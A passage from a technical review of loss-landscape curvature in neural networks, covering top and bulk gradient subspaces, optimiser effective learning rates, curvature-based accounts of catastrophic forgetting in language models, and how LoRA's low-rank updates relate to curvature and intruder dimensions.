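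To compare optimisers, they defined an effective learning rate for each subspace. Let s = θ_t − θ_{t+1} be the step that the optimiser takes, with its sign reversed. The effective learning rate in the top subspace is

η_top = (s · g_top) / ‖g_top‖²

and η_bulk has the same form with g_bulk. They measure how far the weights move against each part of the gradient, per unit of gradient. For plain gradient descent both equal η. The table gives means over the first 1,000 steps of full-batch training.

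| Method | Transformer, top | Transformer, bulk | Fully connected, top | Fully connected, bulk | Convolutional, top | Convolutional, bulk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 | 0.0012 | 0.1005 | 0.0010 | 0.0101 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 | 0.3317 | 0.4021 | 0.0191 | 0.0289 |
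| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 | 0.0356 | 0.7301 | 0.0046 | 0.0802 |

Across these runs, training speed rose with the bulk rate, not with the top rate. With momentum at the usual setting of 0.9, each step adds the current gradient to 0.9 times the accumulated previous ones. A component that stays constant builds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 times its size. One that changes sign at every step ends up at 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − …, or about 0.53 times its size. Momentum therefore amplifies steady movement along the valley about 19 times as much as regular oscillation across it. In the fully connected and convolutional networks, momentum raised the bulk rates almost exactly tenfold.

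For Adam with momentum, the bulk rate was higher than the top rate on all three networks. It was about 20 times higher on two of them. On the Transformer, the bulk rate was 2.66 and the top rate was 0.0004, a ratio in the thousands, but the ratio is unreliable because the top rate had a standard deviation of 0.0101 and its mean is indistinguishable from zero. AdamW, a close variant of Adam, is the standard optimiser for pre-training language models, so a gradient concentrated in a few steep directions does not imply that a language model's weights move in those directions.

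Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *AMUSE*, compared the gradient with the actual weight update in a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it with Muon, an optimiser that developers have used for several large models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4. Muon averages recent gradients for each weight matrix, then makes the singular values of the result roughly equal so that a few strong components no longer dominate the update. At step 4,000, the gradient's projection onto the 30 eigenvectors with the highest curvature had 0.76 of the gradient's length, while the update's projection had only about 0.01 of the update's length. In terms of squared length, these shares are 58% and about 0.01%.

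The comparison with the small classifiers is not exact, because Kim and colleagues computed the gradient and the Hessian from the same batch of 256 sequences rather than the full dataset, so the measured gradient includes that batch's noise. They also tested a version of Muon that increasingly computes its gradients near a running average of the weights. Their length fraction fell from 0.79 at step 2,000 to 0.31 at step 16,000. This fits the valley picture, since averaging cancels displacements to opposite sides of the valley and brings the weights closer to its floor.

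If the bulk component does the learning, enlarging it should speed up training. In *BSFA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the projection test on a Transformer with 2 million weights, then scaled the two components separately. Tripling the top component caused loss spikes but didn't change the overall speed much. Tripling the bulk component made training considerably faster, and tripling both made it diverge. Kim and colleagues scaled the two components of Muon's steps on three small classification tasks and found that each played the same role.

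Zhou and colleagues built an optimiser on this result. To avoid computing Hessian eigenvectors, they estimated the steep directions by applying principal component analysis to the model's recent steps. This works because oscillation makes the steps vary most along those directions. The optimiser then halves the part of each step that lies along the steep directions and enlarges the rest. With the rest enlarged fourfold, a language model with 72 million weights reached a validation loss of 2.49 after 50,000 steps, compared with 2.54 after 100,000 steps with AdamW. Training took 5.9 hours instead of 10.7, but used nearly twice as much memory per processor.

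Experiments on somewhat larger models provide similar evidence. In *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) increased the learning rate and changed the momentum only along flat directions. This sped up training with the optimisers Muon and SOAP on language models with 130 million to 1.3 billion weights. The evidence is less direct than the projection test, because the methods approximate the steep directions and change more than one thing at once. Still, it suggests that steep directions limit stability while flat directions allow progress in models well beyond small classifiers.

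### The steadying role of the top subspace

The projection test began after a period of ordinary training, but Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, used bulk-projected SGD from the first step to test whether a network could do without the top subspace altogether. On 5,000 CIFAR10 images, a convolutional network trained this way at a learning rate of 0.001 reached a test accuracy of about 42%, the same as with ordinary SGD. At a learning rate of 0.01, it reached about 54% with ten steep directions removed, compared with 55% for ordinary SGD.

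Bulk-projected SGD often became unstable at larger learning rates. Sharpness kept rising instead of levelling off as it did under ordinary SGD, and the gradient grew during training. Curvature also rose in directions that the projection did not remove, where it can become too large for the learning rate and cause training to diverge. One would expect this if movement in the steep directions normally holds curvature down.

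Zakarin and Singh also varied when they made the switch. The contrast between the two projections held throughout training except at the beginning. When they switched a network on MNIST at step 30, top-projected SGD kept lowering the loss until about step 50, and during that phase it lowered the loss faster than bulk-projected SGD did. So some learning does happen in the top subspace, but in this network it lasts only a few dozen steps, before the weights reach the valley floor.

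How the two components affect performance on new data is less clear. When Zakarin and Singh weighted the components differently on CIFAR10, emphasising the bulk gave the lowest training losses, but giving relatively more weight to the top subspace gave the highest test accuracies. On MNIST, Song and colleagues had found that removing the top-subspace component did not reduce test accuracy. Both experiments used small networks, and Song and colleagues called their test-accuracy results preliminary.

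The 2018 measurements still hold. Under SGD, the gradient moves into the top subspace, and that subspace persists. Its steep directions also limit the size of the steps and help control the sharpness. But after the first moments of training, learning does not happen in these directions, so the inference that it might was wrong.

### Active and idle directions in the bulk

Although learning happens in the bulk, most bulk directions may have no effect on the task, since the bulk contains almost all of weight space. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) tested this by moving a classifier's weights along a random bulk direction in 20 steps of length 0.1, correcting the direction to stay out of the steep subspace. After a total distance of 2.0, the classifier's behaviour was indistinguishable from its original behaviour.

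In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) found that a network restricted to its "bulk" could not learn, while one restricted to the remaining directions learned normally. This seems to contradict the finding that most learning happens outside the top subspace, but part of the explanation is that their bulk comes from a different matrix, not the one that measures curvature. They trained a network with 4,810 weights on small images of digits and computed the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. It shows how a small change to the initial weights alters the final weights.

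About 3,000 of the matrix's singular values were extremely close to 1. Training almost exactly preserved small changes to the initial weights along the corresponding directions, whose span Belrose and Scherlis call the bulk. It amplified changes along roughly 500 other directions and partly cancelled changes along about 750.

The difference is easy to see if the valley example gains a third weight, z, that does not affect the loss:

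L = ½(1000x² + y² + 0·z²)

The Hessian's bulk contains both y and z, but the training Jacobian's bulk contains only z. After 20,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0001, a change to the initial x has vanished, a change to y has shrunk to about 14% of its size, and a change to z remains exactly as it was. A network restricted to the Hessian's bulk can therefore still learn by moving along y, while one restricted to the Jacobian's bulk cannot learn. The two results are consistent because they use different definitions of the bulk.

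The two experiments also restricted training differently. Song and colleagues recomputed the top subspace at every step, so their network could eventually move in any direction. Belrose and Scherlis fixed one subspace for the whole run. Their network learned effectively when confined to about 300 of the directions along which training cancels changes. When confined to idle directions, it learned effectively only if the subspace had about 4,000 dimensions, which must have included many active directions.

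Learning may therefore still be low-dimensional, but in a subspace other than the top one. Song and colleagues cite an experiment by Li, Tan and colleagues (2023), who trained ResNet8 on CIFAR10 within 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. They found those dimensions by applying principal component analysis to the weights at many points along an earlier run. In the valley example, the same procedure would give a direction close to the y-axis, because the weights move much further along the valley than across it.

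A direction that is idle on the training data can still affect predictions on other kinds of input. When Belrose and Scherlis moved the trained weights along the idle directions, predictions on ordinary test digits hardly changed. On images of random noise, however, the same moves had about as much effect as moves along other directions, and on digits with inverted colours their effect was no longer far smaller.

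## Curvature in large language models and how it governs forgetting

The projection experiments mostly used small networks trained from random weights, often to sort images into ten classes. Fine-tuning a language model starts from weights that already work well and usually uses AdamW rather than plain SGD, and the model chooses each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. It's therefore unclear how much of what was found in classifiers also holds for language models.

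### The gradient during fine-tuning

*Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) appears to be the only work to measure how much of the gradient lies in the steep directions while a language model is fine-tuned. It covers three models from 2019. RoBERTa and GPT-2 Large learned a three-class task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BART learned to summarise news articles.

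Finding many eigenvectors of a large Hessian normally means storing many vectors with one entry per weight, which would take about 3 terabytes for GPT-2 Large. Random projections that roughly preserve lengths and angles were used instead to compress each vector to about a million numbers. This made it possible to search a space of 1,000 dimensions for steep directions, compared with about 90 in earlier work.

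An eigenvalue counted as an outlier if it exceeded 20% of the largest one. The gradient's alignment with the outlier directions was 35% for GPT-2 Large, 27% for RoBERTa and 8% for BART, whereas it was close to 100% in the small classifiers of Gur-Ari and colleagues. If the newer figures are shares of length rather than squared length, the values of f_top are lower, at about 12%, 7% and under 1%. The gradient is still somewhat concentrated in the outlier directions, since a random direction would have almost nothing in so few dimensions, but most of the gradient lies outside them.

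Other regularities weakened too. RoBERTa had six outliers, more than the two or three expected for this task from the pattern in classifiers. Outliers appeared despite layer normalisation, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues had found that batch normalisation made them less distinct.

The same work estimated how many dimensions fine-tuning needs by training inside random subspaces until the model reached 90% of its full performance. RoBERTa needed about 8,000 dimensions for the three-class task. For summarisation, BART needed 17 to 34 million by one measure of quality and all of its roughly 134 million by another. Fine-tuning to generate text may therefore need many more dimensions than fine-tuning to classify it.

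No one seems to have made a comparable measurement of how much of the gradient lies in the steep directions for a modern chat model, or for fine-tuning that weakens refusals. In related work on pre-training, Zhu and colleagues found that the leading directions of the gradient covered much of the top Hessian subspace for single weight matrices in a small language model. But a set of gradient directions can contain the steep directions even if most of the gradient lies outside the steep ones, and results for single matrices leave out the curvature that links one matrix to another.

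### Spectra of larger models

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, measured how much those links matter. They approximated the product of the Hessian and a vector v from two ordinary gradients, a small step ε apart on either side of the current weights:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

They then compared the full product with a simplified version that ignores curvature between layers. In Qwen-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, the simplified version had an average relative error of 94%. In a coding model with 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on programming problems, the error was 121%, and the two results pointed in nearly unrelated directions except in the last layer. Springer and colleagues' module-by-module estimate of the Fisher matrix similarly leaves out interactions between modules.

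Granziol and Juarev also produced the first spectral density, a smoothed distribution of the eigenvalues, for a model with more than 100 billion weights. They used OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights and encyclopaedia text. Their method, Lanczos, repeatedly multiplies a random starting vector by H. After m steps, this gives an m-by-m matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the spectrum of H, most reliably at its extremes.

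The estimate included very large negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev infer that the model has not memorised the text, because the loss still curves downwards in some directions. However, they ran only ten Lanczos steps, so they approximated 120 billion eigenvalues with a handful of numbers. The text sequences were only 64 tokens long (tokens are words and word fragments), and there wasn't enough memory for the usual correction for accumulated rounding errors. They call the plot only indicative. It doesn't establish how many outliers the model has or where its gradient points.

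Their measurements on Pythia-160M, a small research model, are more thorough. They used sequences of up to 2,048 tokens from the model's own training data and applied the correction at every step. Isolated outliers appeared in the spectrum when the step size ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and 0.01 it looked like the spectrum of a random matrix. Small language models can therefore have a few directions of unusually high curvature, as classifiers do, but a badly chosen step size can hide them.

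### A scalable measure of sharpness

Sharpness is also expensive to compute for large models. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They take the optimiser's next update, θ ← θ − ηu, and try different values of η without changing the model. The critical learning rate η_c is the smallest value at which the loss rises, and the critical sharpness is

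λ_c = 2/η_c

The search doubles or halves η until it brackets the critical value, then narrows the bracket. It usually needs five or six evaluations of the loss.

To see what λ_c measures, suppose that the loss is quadratic along the update. It then changes by −η(u·g) + ½η²uᵀHu, which becomes positive when η exceeds 2(u·g)/(uᵀHu). So

λ_c ≈ uᵀHu / (u·g)

For plain gradient descent, u = g, and the right-hand side is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies along its eigenvector. This average equals the sharpness only if the gradient lies entirely along the direction of highest curvature. The gap between critical sharpness and true sharpness therefore reflects how closely the gradient aligns with that direction. For Adam, the same relation holds approximately, after rescaling each parameter as the optimiser does.

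Kalra and colleagues measured λ_c at saved stages of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. It fell rapidly at first, then rose through the rest of pre-training on 4 trillion tokens and through a further 50 billion tokens of more selective data. The learning rate was falling for most of that time, which raises the stability limit 2/η and allows the sharpness to grow. *Taming Curvature* (2026), a separate study of large Transformers, found that spikes in the training loss coincided with spikes in the highest curvature. High-curvature directions seem to limit stability in language models much as they do in small classifiers.

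### The basin around a trained model

Random changes to a language model's weights, by contrast, make the loss landscape look flat almost everywhere. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights. Benchmark scores hardly changed until the noise reached a certain level, then collapsed. They call the region of stable performance a basin. In their account, pre-training creates a basin for basic capabilities, and fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for skills such as mathematics, coding and safety. They tested safety with harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Performance dropped abruptly when they changed the weights along the worst directions instead of random ones.

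A few steep directions are compatible with a wide basin, because a random move almost entirely misses them. If a random move has length s, it changes the loss on average by

½s² × (mean eigenvalue of H)

plus a slope term that averages to zero. Suppose that a model has a billion weights, ten eigenvalues of 1,000 and zeros everywhere else. The mean eigenvalue is 0.00001. A random move of length 0.1 adds about 0.00000005 to the loss, whereas the same move along a steep direction adds 5. Resistance to random noise therefore says little about fine-tuning, which moves the weights in particular directions.

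The basin is also clearer in benchmark scores than in the loss. A model can become less confident in a correct answer without changing it, so its score can stay level while its loss rises.

### The quadratic account of forgetting

When a network loses an old ability as it learns a new one, researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It involves two losses, one for the old data and one for the new. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, estimate the damage from the old loss alone. If the old training brought the weights close to a minimum, the old loss has almost no slope there, and only the curvature term remains:

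increase in old loss ≈ ½κ‖Δθ‖²

Here Δθ is the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and κ is the old loss's curvature along that change:

κ = ΔθᵀH_oldΔθ / ‖Δθ‖²

This κ is again a weighted average of eigenvalues, but the direction of Δθ now sets the weights. Suppose the old loss has an eigenvalue of 20 in one direction and 0.001 in another. If just 1% of a move's squared length lies along the steep direction and the rest along the shallow one, the move adds about 200 times as much to the old loss as a purely shallow move of the same length. Fine-tuning can move the parameters far in flat directions while barely raising the old loss, but even a small steep component can cause most of the increase.

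The steep directions in this formula are those of the old loss. Adam may move the weights very little in the top subspace of the fine-tuning loss and still move them along steep directions of the old one. The gradient shares measured during fine-tuning therefore aren't enough to determine how much a model will forget. That requires the old Hessian and the actual change in weights.

Springer and colleagues apply the same quadratic estimate to safety. The experiments described below tested the estimate, or closely related ideas, on ordinary loss, accuracy and benchmark scores. None measured whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

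Kalra and colleagues came close to measuring the curvature of the pre-training loss during fine-tuning. They measured how far the pre-trained OLMo-2 7B could step along a fine-tuning update before its pre-training loss rose. They computed the update on a mixture of mathematics and the web text used in pre-training. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the relative critical sharpness of the pre-training loss was about ten times that of the other tasks. This sharpness fell as they added web text, and the curves for the tasks crossed at about 70% web text.

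They then trained the model on a billion tokens, varying the share of web text and the learning rate. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were highest with little web text and a learning rate above the measured limit. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, held up best when the learning rate was below that limit. The best compromise was about 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%.

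This measure depends on both curvature and how well the update aligns with the old gradient, though, because it is approximately uᵀH_old u / (u·g_old). Adding web text improves that alignment, which increases the denominator, so part of the fall may come from better alignment rather than lower curvature.

### Pre-training for flatter weights

If the damage depends on κ, a model that starts in a flatter region should forget less. Watts and colleagues tested this by pre-training models with 20 million to 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, using either AdamW or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). They fine-tuned each model on five datasets of code, mathematics, general instructions and music, using a range of learning rates. They then compared the rise in pre-training loss among models that had reached the same fine-tuning loss.

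For the model with 60 million weights and the longest pre-training, fine-tuning on code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 if the model had been pre-trained with AdamW and by about 0.1 if it had been pre-trained with SAM. The benefit of SAM was smallest when fine-tuning on general instructions, perhaps because that dataset most resembles the pre-training text. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models had similar or slightly higher pre-training loss than the AdamW models, so SAM did not make better base models. SAM kept its advantage when the base models had equal loss, so slower learning does not explain the result.

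Two simpler changes to pre-training had similar effects. A higher peak learning rate reduced forgetting, even when it made the base model worse. Shortening the final phase, in which the learning rate falls, also reduced forgetting. Lowering the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but lowering it over the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting.

SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, so another experiment used it only near the end of training. OLMo-2-1B, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, was trained on 50 billion more with either SAM or the standard recipe. The two versions scored almost the same on a suite of general benchmarks, 42.9 with SAM and 43.2 without. The SAM version then lost less benchmark performance than the standard version after most kinds of fine-tuning: 31% and 22% less on two mathematics datasets, and 35%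 less on general instructions. SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on music.

Watts and colleagues then tested the formula on the models with 60 million weights by computing ½ΔθᵀH_oldΔθ from the actual change in weights and comparing it with the actual rise in loss. The formula usually overestimated the damage, so in these experiments it worked better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates but overestimated more as the rate increased, and it was also less accurate after longer pre-training.

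SAM lowered κ along the fine-tuning path, as the explanation requires. However, fine-tuning followed a different path for each base model, so the lower κ could come from a flatter landscape, a different direction or both.

### Learning rates and overtraining

Longer pre-training improves a base model but can make it forget more during fine-tuning. Researchers call this catastrophic overtraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) traced it to learning rates at two stages.

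Four models with a billion weights each all lost some general ability, as measured by six benchmark tasks, after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour. Among models with the same fine-tuning loss, those trained with higher learning rates lost more general ability.

To explain this, the authors examined the first 100 steps of fine-tuning in one model. They measured how far its internal activations had rotated from the base model's, and tried steps of different lengths along each update. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to step length, while the reduction in loss levelled off. Training with large steps therefore has to change the activations more to achieve the same total reduction in loss. Models with equal fine-tuning loss may have moved different distances in weight space, so the extra forgetting could come from a larger ‖Δθ‖, a larger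 κ or both.

The second stage is pre-training, where a falling learning rate seems to make the model sharper. Exact sharpness took too much computation to measure, so Rofin and colleagues added random noise to the weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Two of their five models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, kept a constant learning rate for most of pre-training. Their sensitivity to noise stayed level during that period and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. The timing suggests that the falling learning rate matters more than the number of tokens, although Rofin and colleagues say they cannot claim causality.

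Random noise mainly probes average curvature. The authors checked their measure against the largest Hessian eigenvalue in a model with 14 million weights, but the relation between the two could differ in larger models. Their result seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, who report that basins become wider with more training. Both could be right, because Chen and colleagues judged basin width by benchmark scores, and predicted probabilities can change well before any score falls.

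### Damage without conflicting gradients

Curvature can cause new training to harm an old ability even when their gradients agree, meaning that a small enough step that lowers the new loss also lowers the old one. For example, if a step of length 0.1 follows a direction in which the old loss falls with a slope of 0.1, the slope contributes −0.01 to the change in the old loss. If the curvature in that direction is 20, it contributes +0.1, and the old loss rises by 0.09.

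*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looked for this effect in Pythia-70M. The researchers fine-tuned the model on narrow data mixed with varying amounts of pre-training data. They then trained it on pre-training data alone, which tends to undo fine-tuning, and at each step split the change in the fine-tuning loss into a slope term and a curvature term.

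As the share of narrow data in the earlier fine-tuning increased, the curvature term became more important and curvature along the direction of reversion grew steadily. Curvature could therefore erase fine-tuned behaviour even when the two gradients did not conflict. The setup resembles safety training, which also adds a behaviour that later training may remove. But the model was very small, and the researchers tracked its loss on the fine-tuning data, not its refusals.

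A related question is whether curvature can predict forgetting before much of it has happened. Call the old task A and the new task B. One gradient step on B changes A's gradient to approximately

g_A − ηH_A g_B

Even if g_A is zero at first, a step on B creates a gradient on A, and later steps on B may then increase the loss on A. The length of H_A g_B measures how fast that gradient appears. Kwapong (2026) tested this length as a warning signal in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*. The vector H_A g_B is also one of the two terms in the Lie bracket, H_B g_A − H_A g_B. The bracket times η² is approximately the weights after a step on A and then B, minus the weights after the same steps in the opposite order.

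Kwapong split three image datasets into five two-class tasks and trained small networks on every ordered pair of tasks. The signals came from the first 20 of about 400 steps on the new task. Networks with separate outputs for each task forgot slowly, losing about 1% of accuracy on average in the three setups where they had learned the old task well. Networks whose tasks shared outputs lost 19% to 35%. The table gives the rank correlation between the length of H_A g_B and the eventual rise in A's loss. A value of 1 means the signal ordered the runs perfectly, and 0 means no relation.

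| Setup | Accuracy on a task trained alone | Length of g_A relative to g_B, slow / fast | Correlation, slow forgetting | Correlation, fast forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| FashionMNIST | 99% | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR10, features from a frozen pre-trained network | 97% | 0.07 / 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR10, convolutional network | 78% | 0.94 / 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

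The signal worked in the first three setups but failed in the last, where the network had only half learned the old task. The gradient of the old loss was still large, so that loss was not near a minimum. In slow forgetting, this gradient accounted for 57% of the estimated damage, and H_A g_B has no term for it. The quadratic formula also assumes that the old loss is near a minimum.

The same explanation does not apply to the failure in fast forgetting. Curvature accounted for 77% of the estimated damage there, and the measured curvature term had a correlation of 0.73 with forgetting, but H_A g_B still predicted poorly. Kwapong suggests that this network's Hessian may change quickly along the path, but leaves the question open.

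Kwapong also tested whether the full bracket could work without the old data, using a summary stored at the end of training on A. The summary held A's gradient and the 20 steepest directions of its Hessian. For slow forgetting of well-learned tasks, it predicted about as well as a bracket computed from the old data. It did worse when forgetting was fast, because the weights soon moved away from the point it described. On the CIFAR10 features, the correlation was 0.46 with the summary and 0.81 with the old data. Storing 100 directions instead of 20 raised the summary's correlation only to 0.49, so the main problem was the summary's age rather than its size.

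## What a low-rank update restricts, and what it does not

In the quadratic account of forgetting, the damage depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and how sharply the old loss curves in that direction. LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune a large model with fewer resources, restricts the matrix rank of the weight change, but a low-rank change can still lie along directions where the old loss curves very sharply or hardly at all.

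### How LoRA works

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from a trained weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry. LoRA freezes W₀ and writes the change as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

B is an m × r matrix and A is r × n, so the rank of BA is at most r. Training adjusts only B and A. For an input x, the layer computes W₀x + (α/r)BAx, where the constant α sets the scale of the change.

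For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 8, B and A have 32,768 entries each. LoRA therefore trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the about 16.8 million in the full matrix.

A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model begins unchanged. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix. Leaving out the scale α/r, the gradient is GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. Since B is zero, A does not move at first, and one step of gradient descent gives

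ΔW = −ηGAᵀA

The first step of full fine-tuning would change the weights by −ηG. LoRA's first step uses the same gradient but restricts its input side to the r random directions in A. Once B is nonzero, A also changes and can turn towards more useful directions. Over a whole run, LoRA is therefore not confined to a fixed subspace and can reach any weight change of rank r or less.

After training, one can add BA to W₀, and the model runs as fast as before. LoRA also reduces storage. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, using rank 4 on two matrices per layer cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. According to the survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026), LoRA has become the standard method, and its added matrices often amount to 1% or 2% of the model.

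Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 with updates of different ranks on WikiSQL, which involves turning questions into database queries. They adapted only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text and contain query, key, value and output matrices. The table gives accuracy in per cent, which varied by about 0.5 points between runs.

| Matrices adapted | Rank 1 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
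|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 68.8 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
| Query and value | 73.4 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 73.5 |
| Query, key, value and output | 74.1 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 |

Full fine-tuning reached 73.8%. Adapting a second matrix helped far more than raising the rank from 1 to 64. Hu and colleagues did not expect such small ranks to work for every task. Their example was a task in a different language from the one used for pre-training.

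### Intrinsic dimension

The idea for LoRA came from experiments on how many dimensions training needs. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, trained networks inside random subspaces:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the starting point, P is a fixed random matrix with d columns, and training adjusts only the d numbers in z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. Requiring 100% gave erratic results because tiny changes in accuracy then caused large changes in the measured dimension.

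The method measures how many dimensions a random subspace needs for training within it to succeed. In a toy problem, a vector has 1,000 entries, and the loss is zero if the first hundred add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten constraints leave 990 directions free, and training succeeds once the subspace has ten dimensions. A network with 199,210 weights trained on MNIST needed about 750 dimensions. Across 20 networks whose weight counts differed by a factor of 24, the number needed varied only by a factor of 1.33.

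*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pre-trained language models. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed only 207 dimensions to reach the 90% mark on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. It needed 774 on a similar task with about a hundred times as many examples. The number of dimensions needed fell as pre-training went on and tended to be lower in larger models.

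Hu and colleagues hypothesized by analogy with this that fine-tuning changes weights by a low-rank amount. Training confined to a few dimensions can still produce a full-rank change, so the evidence for their hypothesis is that LoRA works.

Intrinsic dimension also differs from a count of steep directions. It counts constraints, and in principle a constraint with a slight effect on the loss counts as much as one with a large effect. The required accuracy determines how many of the slight ones matter. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the measured value depends on this accuracy and on the optimiser, so it isn't a property of the loss alone. It also depends on the task, and the work on gradient sketches found that summarisation can need tens of millions of dimensions.

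### Steep and flat changes of rank one

A single linear layer is enough to separate rank from curvature. Suppose that the layer computes Wx, that the loss is half the squared distance between Wx and a target, averaged over the data, and that W is already optimal. A change ΔW then raises the loss by exactly

½E‖ΔWx‖²

where E is the average over inputs. Let the inputs have mean zero, with variance 100 along a unit vector a and 0.01 along a perpendicular unit vector b. Let u be a unit vector in the space of outputs. The change uaᵀ adds (a·x)u to the output, whose squared length averages 100, so the loss rises by 50. The change ubᵀ raises it by only 0.005. Both changes have rank one and length 1, yet one does 10,000 times as much damage.

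A high-rank change doesn't necessarily raise the loss much. Suppose 100 perpendicular input directions each have variance 0.01, and a change connects each of them to a different output with strength 0.1. This change has rank 100 and length 1, and it also raises the loss by 0.005. A rank limit alone therefore can't guarantee that fine-tuning preserves an old behaviour, such as general knowledge or the refusal of harmful requests.

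In a deep network, curvature also depends on what later layers do with the output. *CTR-LoRA* (2025) uses a standard approximation in which the curvature along a rank-one change uvᵀ is

E[(v·x)²] × E[(u·δ)²]

where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The direction is steep if inputs are often large along v and the loss is sensitive to outputs along u. The method then scores candidate rank-one changes by their squared slope divided by their curvature, and assigns rank where the score is highest. Such a ranking would be pointless if all changes of equal rank were equally steep.

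Measurements on LoRA itself show similar variation. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared versions of LoRA that differ in the starting values of A and B. At rank 128 in the language model Qwen3, OLoRA and LoRA-GA started with a highest curvature up to 100 times that of ordinary LoRA, and they needed much lower learning rates. However, this is the curvature with respect to A and B, not W. For example, doubling A while B is zero quadruples the curvature with respect to B but doesn't change the loss as a function of W.

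Steep directions are also easy to confuse with the principal directions of a weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular vectors uᵢ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the singular vectors vᵢ. The sizes σᵢ are called singular values. The principal directions are those with the largest σᵢ. They describe how strongly W acts on its inputs, and we can compute them from W without any data or loss. Suppose the layer above multiplies inputs along a by 0.1 and inputs along b by 10, sending them to different outputs. Its principal direction corresponds to b, but the steep changes are those that act on a.

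Hu and colleagues compared a rank-4 LoRA change with the original query matrix in a middle layer of GPT-3. The original matrix had a size of 21.67 within its own four leading directions, 0.32 within the four directions of the change, and 0.02 within random directions. The change itself had a size of 6.91, so LoRA had amplified directions that were present but weak in the original matrix by a factor of about twenty. The experiment did not test whether those directions had high curvature.

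### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning can perform equally well on a new task and still leave the weights in different states. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024; NeurIPS 2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing vectors, while LoRA often added new ones that had large singular values and were nearly perpendicular to all the original vectors. The paper calls these new vectors intruder dimensions.

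To count intruders, the researchers compared the ten leading singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix with all the original singular vectors. A vector was an intruder if its cosine with every original vector was below a threshold. In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared at ranks up to at least 256. Intruders were absent at rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics, and almost always absent after full fine-tuning.

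Concentration helps to explain why LoRA produces intruders more readily than full fine-tuning. A rank-one change of length 10 has a singular value of 10. Spread evenly over 4,096 components, the same length gives each a singular value of only 0.16, too small to displace the leading vectors of the original matrix. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) derives a law for the size of change at which an intruder appears in a given layer. In tests on 18 LoRA-trained models, the law was correct to within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Full fine-tuning spread its change so widely that every layer stayed far below the threshold.

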